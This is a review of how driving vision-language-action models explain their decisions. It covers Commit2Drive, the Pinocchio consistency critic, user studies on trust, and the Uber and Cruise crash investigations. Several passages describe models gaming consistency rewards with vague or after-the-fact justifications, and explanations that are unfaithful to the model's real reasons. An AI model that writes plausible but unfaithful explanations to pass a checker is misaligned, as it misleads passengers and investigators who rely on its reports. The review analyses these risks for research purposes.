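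Commit2Drive applies the idea of alternative futures to the model's own decisions. Each decision combines a speed class (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) with a target, such as "stop within 16 metres". Zhang and colleagues call this a commitment because a fixed rule can check any path against it. A path counts as a stop if its final speed is below 0.5 metres per second. Otherwise, the class depends on whether the speed changes by more than 1 metre per second.

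Commit2Drive, which builds on an earlier model called MindDrive, first corrected the training labels. In MindDrive's training data, the stated speed decision matched what the expert did over the next three seconds in only 40.0% of frames. A model that imitated these labels perfectly would often state a decision that contradicted its own path. The new labels are derived directly from the expert's path, so they match it by construction.

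For each frame, the researchers then kept the route of the expert's path but changed the speed along it to produce a version for each of the other classes. They excluded versions that would hit another road user or break one of three rules about red lights and stop signs. The planner trains on the remaining versions. Since the images are the same for every version of a frame, the planner can determine which path to produce only from the commitment.

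Finally, Commit2Drive passes the commitment to the planner as a numerical code calculated only from the speed class, the target and the car's current speed. The code therefore can't carry visual information that the commitment leaves out, the way the stored representation of a word can in Alpamayo. However, the planner also receives a separate summary of the scene.

The following table compares three models on the same ten simulated routes. It shows how often each model's stated decision disagreed with the plan made at that moment and with the car's motion afterwards.

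| Model | Disagrees with the plan | Disagrees with the actual motion |
|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 19.4% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% |

MindDrive's figures probably exaggerate the problem. On the full set of routes, the most common mismatch paired a decision to maintain a slow, moderate or fast speed with a plan to accelerate. If "maintain moderate speed" means driving at a moderate speed, a car that is still going slowly has to accelerate to follow that decision.

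The interventions are less open to this objection. When Zhang and colleagues forced a different decision, Commit2Drive's plan followed it in at least 99% of frames for every speed class, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive's. Among these methods, this is the strongest evidence that training can make a path depend on a stated decision.

The evidence covers only the decision, such as "stop within 16 metres", and not the reason for it. The model receives short facts about the scene, such as the state of the traffic light, when it makes the decision, but the test does not show which of these facts caused the decision. The method also does not cover steering, because the navigation command determines the route.

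The interventions also changed the commitment rather than the sentence a passenger would read. The two should normally match because the model learns both from the same label, but the planner uses only the commitment.

The right-hand column matters more to a passenger. In about half of the frames, Commit2Drive's decision did not match what the car then did, because the model makes a new decision at every step and may abandon the previous one. SimLingo's commentary described the car's actual motion much better, even though it often contradicted the plan. A sentence can therefore control the plan or accurately forecast the car's motion without doing both.

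### Obeying a bad decision

A planner that always follows its stated decision will also follow a wrong one. On the full validation set, Zhang and colleagues set the stated decision to "accelerate" in 10,795 of the 10,806 labelled frames, and the plan followed it in 99.1% of them. A red light applied to the car's lane in 22.8% of the labelled frames, or about 2,460. Even if all the exceptions were at red lights, the planner still accelerated in about 95% of the red-light frames.

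This is the trade-off between faithfulness and robustness that Nguyen and colleagues describe. Commit2Drive manages it by limiting which decisions the model can make instead of weakening their influence. In normal driving, the model can't choose to accelerate or keep speed if it has detected a red light for its lane. But the collision check used in training relied on recordings of what other road users did next, which a car doesn't have in real driving. The restriction also wouldn't apply if the model missed the red light.

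Because the planner reliably follows the decisions it is given, other software can also control it. When Zhang and colleagues added simple rules for red lights and imminent collisions, the planner followed 7,372 of the rules' 7,375 decisions. Following them did not improve the driving overall, and the driving score fell slightly, from 53.09 to 51.57.

### A critic that checks five links

Commit2Drive's fixed rule works because speed is easy to measure. Foutter and colleagues wanted to reward consistency in ordinary sentences, so they trained a critic called Pinocchio, a model that scores another model's output. It scores the five links between scene, text and trajectory that their consistency checks cover.

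To train the critic, they assembled 40,000 examples in equal parts from four sources:

- machine-written annotations of real drives
- outputs from their own planner before RL
- examples in which they had swapped one part with another drive
- examples in which Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, had introduced a subtle contradiction

Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled each link as consistent or inconsistent. Four people checked 100 examples, and Gemini agreed with their majority view, where they had one, in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. The finished critic reproduced Gemini's labels with a balanced accuracy of 78% to 94% and was least accurate on links that required comparing text with the scene.

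The planner, which is separate from Alpamayo, writes a description, a justification and a manoeuvre, followed by 24 points covering six seconds. During RL, each attempt earned

R = −ADE + Σ log P(link is consistent) + F

where ADE is measured against the human driver's path, the sum covers the five links, and F is 1 for a correctly formatted output and −10 otherwise.

Because of the logarithm, one clear failure lowers the sum sharply. If the critic gives all five links a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If it gives four links 0.99 and the other 0.05, the sum is about −3.0. The difference is equivalent to the penalty for 2.5 metres of additional displacement error.

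Foutter and colleagues trained other copies of the planner with different rewards on drives in the United States, then tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Gemini scored the consistency of all outputs.

| Reward used in RL | ADE (metres) | All five links consistent | Description fits image | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.117 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
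| Trajectory accuracy | 4.169 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Judge compares output with reference | 4.282 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Own text compared with swapped text | 4.196 | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Critic, accuracy and format | 4.324 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

With the critic as the reward, 61.4% of outputs passed every check, compared with 57.5% for the judge and 43.4% for trajectory accuracy. The abstract's gains of 4% and 18% are these differences in percentage points. On scenes from the United States, the gains were 2.4 and 17.4 points. Accuracy fell only slightly, with displacement error in Germany about 4% higher than with the accuracy reward. But almost 39% of the critic-trained model's outputs still failed at least one check.

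The judge's reward did better than the critic's on grounding. The critic's advantage came from the links between text and trajectory, which are also the links it could assess more reliably.

The reward based on swapped text is higher when the planner's path is more probable after its own text than after text that implies another manoeuvre. Of all the rewards, this one comes closest to rewarding dependence on the text, yet it barely changed the consistency score. A judge who reads only the finished output can't tell whether the path depended on the text, so the table doesn't show whether the reward increased that dependence.

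### Hazards added to the scene

Foutter and colleagues then tested whether consistency training made the planner respond better to unusual events. For 66 of the German scenes, they had Gemini edit the front-camera image to add one hazard, such as a fire in the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. Gemini also scored each model's responses by comparing its output before and after the edit, and only full marks counted as a success.

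| Model | Text responds | Trajectory responds | Both respond and match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the critic | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with the judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for trajectory accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The reported 1.6-fold improvement is the ratio of 7.6% to 4.6%. With 66 scenes, those rates correspond to five successes and three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

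The middle column provides better evidence. The critic-trained planner's trajectory responded properly in 21 scenes, compared with 16 for the version trained for accuracy and about 10 for Alpamayo-1.5. The larger difference, from Alpamayo-1.5, is less likely to be chance, but that model has a different design and training data, so the critic may not be the cause.

In the same column, the critic-trained planner's text responded properly to the hazard in only 12 scenes, so anyone relying on the text would have lacked an adequate description of the hazard in at least nine scenes where the trajectory dealt with it. The text may have left the hazard out entirely in some of these, but vague or partly wrong mentions also missed full marks.

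### Text that only looks consistent

Passing the five checks does not prove faithfulness, so a planner can earn the critic's reward without basing its path on its text. For instance, it can learn to predict the path it is about to plan and write a reason to match.

A model can also earn the reward by writing vague text. Gemini labelled the critic's training data under instructions that treat a justification as consistent with the trajectory if it makes no specific claim about motion. "Conditions here call for careful driving" would pass whether the car stopped or accelerated. NVIDIA's researchers had criticised older driving datasets for sentences of this kind, and a reward that accepts them could lead the model to produce them.

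The format limits this problem because the planner must also choose its manoeuvre from a fixed list, and the critic compares that choice with the trajectory. Agreement between the two rose to 82.5%, from 73.6% with the accuracy reward, and vague wording can't explain that gain. A researcher could test the justifications by counting their specific claims about speed and direction before and after RL. If consistency rose while the number of claims fell, the planner would have learned to write vaguer justifications.

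Another weakness in the scoring is that Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the results. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of unsupported reason, the critic can learn to accept it, the planner can learn to write it, and Gemini will then approve it in the final test. The human check on 100 examples came before the planner was trained against the critic, so it does not cover text that the planner learned to write for this reward. Human ratings of the final outputs would help detect the problem.

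A driving model's stated decision can agree with its plan without having much influence on it. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a weaker version of Commit2Drive, retrained with only the expert's path for each scene and none of the alternatives. Its stated decision still agreed with its plan in 75% of frames. But when they forced each possible decision in turn, the plan followed all of them in only 32.4% of frames, compared with 99.0% for the full method. The second test is stricter because a frame fails if the plan departs from any one of the forced decisions. Even so, a developer who looked only at the 75% would have greatly overestimated how much the stated decision controlled the car.

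## How do explanations change what people trust the car to do?

Passengers can check a model's explanation only by comparing it with the road and the way the car moves. They can't test it by replacing the model's text or erasing a pedestrian from its camera images. User studies show how people respond to explanations under these limits, although researchers wrote or edited the explanations in the main driving experiments.

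### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

People can rely on a car without trusting it, because reliance is behaviour and trust is an attitude. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) uses a common definition from automation research, in which a person trusts a system if they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. A driver relies on a car when he leaves the braking to it. A nervous passenger in a robotaxi may trust the car very little but still rely on it completely, because she has no pedals to control it with.

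Calibrated trust matches how well the car performs. Suppose a car gives way at 99% of zebra crossings in daylight but only 80% in fog. A passenger with calibrated trust relaxes in daylight and watches the road in fog. An explanation that raises her trust equally in both conditions reassures her without helping her judge when to watch the road.

An experiment can measure how well trust is calibrated only if the car sometimes performs badly. In the main driving experiments on explanations, the automation worked properly throughout, so they can show whether trust rose or fell but not whether it became better calibrated.

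### Messages about the action and the reason

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared messages about what a car is doing with messages about why. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator at Stanford University. They controlled the car themselves, but it braked automatically when an obstacle or pedestrian suddenly appeared. Just before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", and a third heard a message combining the two. A control group heard nothing.

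Drivers who heard the reason rated the car higher on an index of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed. The average was 24.3 with the reason and 21.4 without it, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, going over the edge of the road an average of 2.8 times, compared with 1.1 for drivers who heard the combined message. Koo and colleagues suggest that the message encouraged drivers to leave responsibility to the car, even for steering, which it did not control. If so, a true statement increased reliance and made the driving less safe. However, only road-edge crossings, out of six safety measures, showed a significant effect (p ≈ 0.01). If the six measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 6% of the time.

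The researchers also conclude that the combined message made drivers anxious, but their published averages seem to contradict this. They state that higher scores mean better feelings, and the combined message has the higher of the two averages they report.

All these messages were scripted and true. An obstacle was always present, and the simulator braked because of it, so the participants had no unfaithful explanation to detect.

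### Explanations before and after the action

Du and colleagues tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulated car that did all the driving. Each person took four rides of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per ride. They heard no explanations on one ride. On the other three, they either heard a scripted explanation seven seconds before the car acted, heard one within a second afterwards, or heard the reason in advance and had to approve the action.

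People trusted the car most when it explained an action before taking it. The type of ride accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust ratings that remained after allowing for differences between people. But average trust across the rides with explanations before and after the action was not significantly higher than on the silent ride. People trusted the car less, and considered it less intelligent, when it asked for approval than when it simply announced its actions.

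Different events may explain part of the difference, because the paper doesn't list the same ones for each ride. In the silent ride, for example, a vehicle swerved ahead, while in the ride with advance explanations the car changed route to avoid heavy traffic. The explanations again matched the scripted events, so participants in this study also had no unfaithful explanations to detect.

Anxiety did not differ significantly between the rides. In a 2016 experiment that Du and colleagues review, advance explanations did reduce anxiety, and drivers also felt more alert and more in control. Those drivers shared control with the car, so unexplained braking may have alarmed them more than it would alarm someone who was not driving. Du and colleagues also describe a 2018 study in which people who were given an explanation after the car had asked them to take over felt they understood the system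 better but did not trust it significantly more.

Giving passengers seven seconds' notice of a manoeuvre would be difficult for a current driving VLA. An Alpamayo trajectory covers only 6.4 seconds, so the text would have to announce a manoeuvre the model had not yet planned. A model may also abandon its stated decision at the next step, as Commit2Drive often did. Passengers may learn to distrust early explanations if the car often does something other than what was announced.

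### Explanations that are visibly wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how people respond to errors. They showed simulated driving videos online to 232 people in the United States, with an average age of 23.6. Each person watched nine situations three times. The driving was identical each time, but the explanation changed. For a car slowing for a pedestrian, the three versions were:

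- "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

The researchers wrote these sentences in the style of Kim and colleagues' explanations. The first three ratings in the table run from 0 to 10.

| Response after the video | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort with relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
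| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Explanations that gave a wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by almost 1.5 points, although the driving had not changed. Among the explanations that named the wrong action, those describing a manoeuvre that would have caused a crash lowered confidence by a further 0.45 points. People apparently treated the text as information about what the car might do, and not just as an incorrect description of what it had done.

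Participants saw each situation three times, which made the errors easy to notice. A passenger who hears one explanation while looking at her phone might miss them. The study also had no version without explanations, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. And participants only said whether they would take control; they might act differently in a moving car.

Kaufman and colleagues recommend that developers who can improve only one part of an explanation start with the action, but their figures offer little support for this. Making the reason wrong lowered comfort by 1.11 points, and making the action wrong as well lowered it by another 0.77. The first error may always lower comfort more than the second, whichever part is wrong, but the experiment never tested a wrong action with a right reason. Koo and colleagues' results are another reason for caution in cars that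 share control with a driver, because drivers who heard only the action drove worst.

### Detailed explanations that reveal mistakes

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether passengers prefer vague explanations that hide a car's mistakes. Thirty-nine people each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality simulator. The researchers used decision-tree software to generate the explanations from templates, then edited the results by hand.

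On one ride, the explanations were vague, describing both red and green lights as a "traffic sign" and a bicycle as a "vehicle". On the other two rides, the explanations were specific. One ride had a single error in 22 explanations, which described a car as a van. The other had errors in 12 of 24, such as describing a green traffic light as switched off. The car drove safely on all three rides, and the errors did not affect its driving.

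| Response after the ride | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| People who commented that explanations were implausible | 13% | 8% | 64% |

Anxiety was about 0.8 standard deviations higher when half of the specific explanations were wrong than when almost all were right. The paper's abstract also states that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but safety ratings for vague explanations differed by only 0.04 points from those for specific explanations that were almost all right, and the difference was not significant.

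One participant thought the car with vague explanations understood its surroundings better, because the explanations were correct. But calling a bicycle a "vehicle" is correct whether or not the model has recognised the bicycle. A developer could therefore keep passengers satisfied by making the explanations vaguer, without fixing the perception errors.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than half of a driving VLA's explanations match the scene. If a dashboard displayed these explanations unfiltered, many passengers would probably notice the mismatches.

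### Errors that passengers can't see

In both experiments with errors, participants could find the mistakes by looking at the road. But an explanation can also name a real pedestrian who had no effect on the braking. The table shows four cases in which a car slows and its display reads "slow down for the pedestrian".

| | The text gives the real cause | The text does not give the real cause |
|---|---|---|
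| A pedestrian is crossing | The car slowed for her, and the passenger is rightly reassured. | The car slowed for the vehicle ahead, and the passenger is wrongly reassured. |
| There is no pedestrian | The car slowed for a figure on a poster, and the passenger is rightly worried about its planning. | The car slowed for a bend and the text invented the pedestrian. The passenger is worried, but the planning may be sound. |

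Kaufman and colleagues argue that ordinary people can spot errors in driving explanations more easily than errors in medical ones, because they know the rules of the road. This is true of errors about the scene or the manoeuvre, which a passenger can check by looking out of the window. But she can't see what happened inside the model, and knowing how to drive doesn't help her judge whether an explanation gives the real cause of the car's action.

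Whether a passenger should lose confidence after a visible error in an explanation also depends on whether the explanation is faithful. If a pedestrian is crossing and the text says "a cyclist is crossing", the text may reflect what the planner used. In that case the planner has mistaken the pedestrian for a cyclist, and some loss of confidence is sensible. If only the text generator made the mistake, the error shows little about the driving. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study lowered their opinion of the driving without knowing which was the case, although the researchers had changed only the explanations.

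A regular passenger might eventually discover that an explanation is unfaithful. For example, the display might always give a pedestrian as the reason for slowing when there is also a vehicle ahead, but one day a pedestrian steps out on an empty road and the car does not slow. This amounts to a chance scene intervention in which the vehicle is removed. The passenger gets this evidence about the cause at a dangerous moment, and may dismiss it as a single mistake.

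### Studies of text that models generated

Ehsan and colleagues asked people to rate sentences their network generated for a computer agent playing Frogger. In one study, participants compared these sentences with those from a simpler baseline and with explanations written by people. They rated their confidence in the agent, how human each sentence seemed, whether it justified the move, and how easy it was to understand. A second study examined which style people preferred, including when the agent failed or did something unexpected.

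People preferred detailed rationales where the context allowed, because these helped them form a stable mental model of the agent. But the rationales do not necessarily reflect how the agent made its decisions, so that mental model could be wrong, and none of the four ratings would show the error.

In their earlier work on London driving, Omeiza and colleagues also measured plausibility, by having people judge generated explanations. The judges found explanations of stopping and moving off more intelligible and plausible than explanations of lane changes.

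More recent studies use text from vision-language models but measure much the same thing. In *UniDrive* (2026), 25 licensed drivers compared explanations from different driving models and chose UniDrive's as more trustworthy 82% of the time. The paper treats this as evidence that people perceive its explanations as more reliable. But the participants had no information about what caused each model's output, so they could also have chosen a fluent post-hoc rationalisation.

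*Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) recruited 45 people with at least five years of driving experience. They analysed driving scenes themselves and then saw generated responses to the same scenes. The researchers measured their trust at the start and the end. Participants could check a response against their own understanding of the scene, but not whether it reflected the model's reasons.

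Surveys show that people want explanations. *What's Happening* (2025), which presents another system for generating them, reports that 27 of 30 participants believed their trust would improve significantly if an automated car could explain its actions. Those participants were predicting their own trust, whereas Du and colleagues measured trust after rides in a simulator and found that it depended on when the explanation came.

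### Comfort and judgement

Some benefits of explanations don't require causal faithfulness. If a passenger hears "emergency vehicle approaching, stopping" before the car stops, the stop is less likely to startle her. The explanation would provide most of this benefit as long as the car does stop (text-action consistency) and an emergency vehicle is approaching (grounding), even if the model stopped for some other reason.

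The same explanation may also make people less critical. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studied readers of flawed chain-of-thought explanations outside driving. Agreement with the model's answer had the strongest influence on trust, even when the reasoning was flawed, and readers who agreed and trusted more detected fewer errors. In a car, agreeing with the answer would mean approving of the manoeuvre, so a passenger who would also have slowed down would have little reason to question the car's explanation for doing so.

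The wider evidence is mixed. Kaufman and colleagues cite one study in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. They also cite studies in which explanations sometimes reduced overreliance and sometimes increased it. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones. If that also holds in cars, a rise in trust would be poor evidence that an explanation had told the passenger anything useful.

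### Varying faithfulness alone

The effect of faithfulness itself is harder to test, because the faithful and unfaithful explanations have to be equally convincing. Researchers could test it in a simulator with two cars. Car A slows for pedestrians, and car B slows only when the vehicle ahead slows. In a learning phase, participants watch scenes in which a pedestrian crosses and the vehicle ahead slows at the same time, so both cars behave identically.

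One group reads "slowing for the pedestrian" with every scene, another reads "slowing for the vehicle ahead", and a control group gets no explanation. Both explanations fit every scene, and separate raters could check beforehand that the two are equally plausible. Each explanation is faithful for one of the two cars and unfaithful for the other.

At this stage, faithfulness can't affect how participants feel about the car, because faithful and unfaithful explanations come with the same video. Faithfulness matters when people use the explanation to predict what the car will do in a new situation. In the test phase, participants see a pedestrian crossing with no vehicle ahead. The video stops before the car reacts, and they say whether it will slow and whether they would take over. The percentages in the table are invented to show how the scoring works.

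| Text in the learning phase | Expect the car to slow | Correct about car A | Correct about car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slowing for the pedestrian" | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| "Slowing for the vehicle ahead" | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 30% |

With these figures, mentioning the pedestrian improves predictions by 20 percentage points when the explanation is faithful and worsens them by 20 when it is not. Participants trust both cars equally, but that trust is calibrated only for car A, because nine out of ten people would expect car B to slow when it is about to drive on. If all three groups made the same predictions, that would suggest people don't use stated reasons to predict the car's behaviour, and faithfulness would matter less to passengers than to engineers.

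The test should also include scenes with a slowing vehicle ahead and no pedestrian, so that participants can't score well by always expecting the car to slow. Researchers could then show participants what each car did and measure how quickly they stopped believing an unfaithful explanation.

None of these studies ran this experiment, and a search found no other driving study that did, though one may exist. Kaufman et al. and Omeiza et al. made explanations less plausible whenever they made them wrong, so their results can't separate the effect of wrong explanations from the effect of implausible ones.

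A version with a real driving VLA may also be possible. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* describes a method that changes how strongly the text influences the trajectory in Alpamayo models without retraining them. At each step of generating a trajectory, the decoder calculates a direction with the text (v₁) and without it (v₀), then combines them as

v = v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀)

The normal model has w = 1, and setting w to 0 removes the text's influence. Researchers could show people the same text with both versions, first in learning scenes where the two plans match and then in test scenes where they differ. Learning scenes should be easy to find for Alpamayo-1.5, since deleting its text barely changed its plans on real recordings. A sentence can correctly describe the cause of a plan without influencing it, so before the test the researchers would still have to alter the scenes to check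 that the text names the real cause in one version and not in the other.

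## Can a generated explanation help to establish why a crash happened?

A crash investigator needs to find out what the car detected, what it planned, what its brakes and steering did, and why. In their 2021 survey, Omeiza and colleagues discuss the Molly problem, posed by the International Telecommunication Union, in which a self-driving car with nobody inside hits a girl crossing the road alone, and there are no witnesses. They argue that an explanation of what the car observed, and which rules and signs it acted on, would give investigators clues to the cause.

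This is a modest claim, since a clue can be worth following even if it turns out to be wrong. Reports on two real crashes show that investigators need much more than a clue to establish a cause. Neither investigation relied on text from a driving model.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was dark, there was no crosswalk, and the car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 miles per hour. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

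| Seconds before impact | System's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
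| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Investigators needed the system's design rules, which appear in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, to interpret these labels. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. So each time the woman's label changed, the system discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road.

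The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Another rule then delayed braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared. It could not, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

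The logged speeds allow a rough check of this account. The car was moving at about 19.3 metres per second when it recognised the emergency, and it covered about 22 metres before impact. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of

v² / (2d) = 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s²

which is above the system's limit.

The car had also begun to slow slightly for a planned right turn at the next junction. A driving VLA in control might have written "slowing for the right turn ahead", which would have matched the scene and the trajectory and given the real cause of the slowing. But investigators needed to know why the car had not braked for the woman. Crashes often depend on something the car failed to do, and a rationale usually explains only what the car is doing.

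Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software and reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is evidence that the newer software would have handled the scene better. But the newer software included several changes, and the test could not show which one made the difference. Uber could have learned more about the cause by changing one rule at a time in the old version, for example by keeping an object's earlier positions after its label changed.

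### Two movements in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then moved forward again, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). A filing by Cruise (2024) contains two reports that the company commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes.

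Exponent traced the second movement to a series of errors. Just before impact, the lidar sensors that fed the collision detector could pick up only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the detector placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the system did not classify the position as a place to stop.

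The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It stopped again because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, and the system treated this as a fault. It had briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but had not classified or tracked them.

Exponent also concluded that the Cruise system's intermittent classification of the pedestrian before impact did not explain its response after the collision. After a collision, the system treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, so a steady "pedestrian" label would have led to the same response. The Tempe crash might have suggested that the classification was at fault, and someone who knew about the intermittent label but not this rule could easily have drawn that conclusion.

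A generated rationale might have been useful here. If the car had logged "pulling over after a side impact", and that text had accurately described its decision, investigators would have known to check where the impact was. They would still have needed the lidar data to find out why the system had got the location wrong, and the map to find the other error.

Experts can also interpret the same logs differently. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car could have stopped in time. He cites Exponent's own calculation that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. The car sent its braking command only 0.25 seconds before contact.

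Exponent and Koopman disagree partly about which standard to compare the car against. Exponent emphasises what a reasonable human driver could have done, while Koopman also considers what the car's sensors and computers made possible. Neither the logs nor a generated rationale can settle which standard to use.

### Checking accounts against records

In both cases, investigators compared people's accounts with recorded data. The operator of the Uber car told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes, and her phone records showed that she had been streaming a television programme.

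Cruise's communications team drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team did not yet know that the car had then moved again, dragging the pedestrian. About three and a half hours later, an engineer who had examined data from the company's remote assistance centre told colleagues about the second movement. The statement was plausible, and true of the first two seconds, but it left out the dragging.

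Cruise's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, also left out the dragging, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million. Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that staff intended to mislead regulators. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company that passed on a generated explanation it knew conflicted with the logs would presumably take a similar risk.

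Independent records are especially valuable for these checks. In Tempe, the NTSB compared Uber's data with data from Volvo's control modules and found that the two matched on the car's motion. The modules covered only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact and contained no object labels, so the evidence about how the system classified the woman came from Uber alone. A logged rationale would likewise come from a single source, the driving computer, so investigators would need some assurance that nobody had edited it later.

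### Recording rules and the ethical black box

Recording rules have traditionally required much less data than investigators used in Tempe and San Francisco. The US regulation on event data recorders, adopted in 2006, lists signals such as speed, brake use and seat-belt status around the time of a crash. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, requires a time-stamped record of events such as the system switching on or off, or prompting the driver to take over. Neither rule originally required a record of how the system classified other road users, or of any text it generated. Regulators can amend these lists, so a company has to check the version in force.

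NHTSA's standing general order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Exponent's evidence included the report that Cruise submitted under this order. A duty to report a crash does not by itself require a company to keep the data needed to explain it, so an investigator may have to ask each company whether it stores generated text.

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that records sensor data and the robot's internal state. A driving VLA's generated text could be part of that record.

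Text takes up far less storage than video. A model that generates 100 characters ten times a second produces about 3.6 megabytes of text an hour, while four cameras that each produce 5 megabits of compressed video per second fill about 9 gigabytes. A company might therefore keep the text and discard the images, which would leave investigators with an explanation they could not test.

Compressed video may not be enough either. Compression alters the images slightly, and even weak noise changed some of Alpamayo-R1's texts in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's tests. For an exact replay, the recorder would have to keep the images as the model received them.

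### Three kinds of generated text

After a crash, investigators might come across three kinds of generated explanation, each of which is evidence of something different:

| Text | What it is evidence of | What to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Logged before the action | What the model wrote at that moment | The exact text and its time, the trajectory, the model version and settings, all inputs and the random seed |
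| Regenerated from saved inputs | What the saved model writes when it runs on those inputs | The same model version, settings, inputs and seed, with the original text and trajectory for comparison |
| Written by a separate model asked to explain the crash | What that model infers from the material it receives | Its version and settings, the question, and all the material it received |

Text logged before the action is the most useful kind of generated explanation for reconstructing events. If the model generates its text before its trajectory, the log also shows which words were available to the part that plans the path, but not whether they affected the plan. Investigators can test that only if they can rerun the model under the same conditions.

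If the original explanation was not logged, a regenerated one can replace it only if the replay is exact. One way to check this is to compare the replayed trajectory with the logged one. If they differ, something about the model, its inputs or its settings has changed, and the new text may differ from the original as well.

The random seed matters because a model such as Alpamayo-R1 often writes different text for the same scene. Suppose that a model writes "stop" in 80% of runs and "keep speed" in the other 20%. Two runs with independent seeds agree in

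0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of cases. Without the original seed, almost a third of single replays would therefore contradict what the model wrote before the crash. Many replays would reveal how often the model writes each text, but not which one it wrote on the day.

If someone asks the driving model a new question after the crash, such as "Why didn't you stop?", the answer may have little to do with the model's earlier plan. The question was not part of the original input, so the answer is a new output.

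A further disadvantage of a separate model is that it is usually given the outcome. Huang and colleagues' teacher model made up more when it had hindsight, and a model told that a car hit a pedestrian may also produce a convincing cause to fit that outcome. Investigators could reduce this risk by giving the model only the data from before the impact. It might still suggest causes that they had overlooked, but they would have to confirm each one from the records.

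### "Stop for the pedestrian"

Suppose a driving VLA controls a car approaching a zebra crossing at 10 metres per second. The car logs "stop for the pedestrian", but keeps its speed and hits her two seconds later. Mayumu and colleagues use almost the same sentence as an example, and argue that falsely stating that the car will stop may be worse than giving no explanation, because it encourages people to trust the car when they shouldn't.

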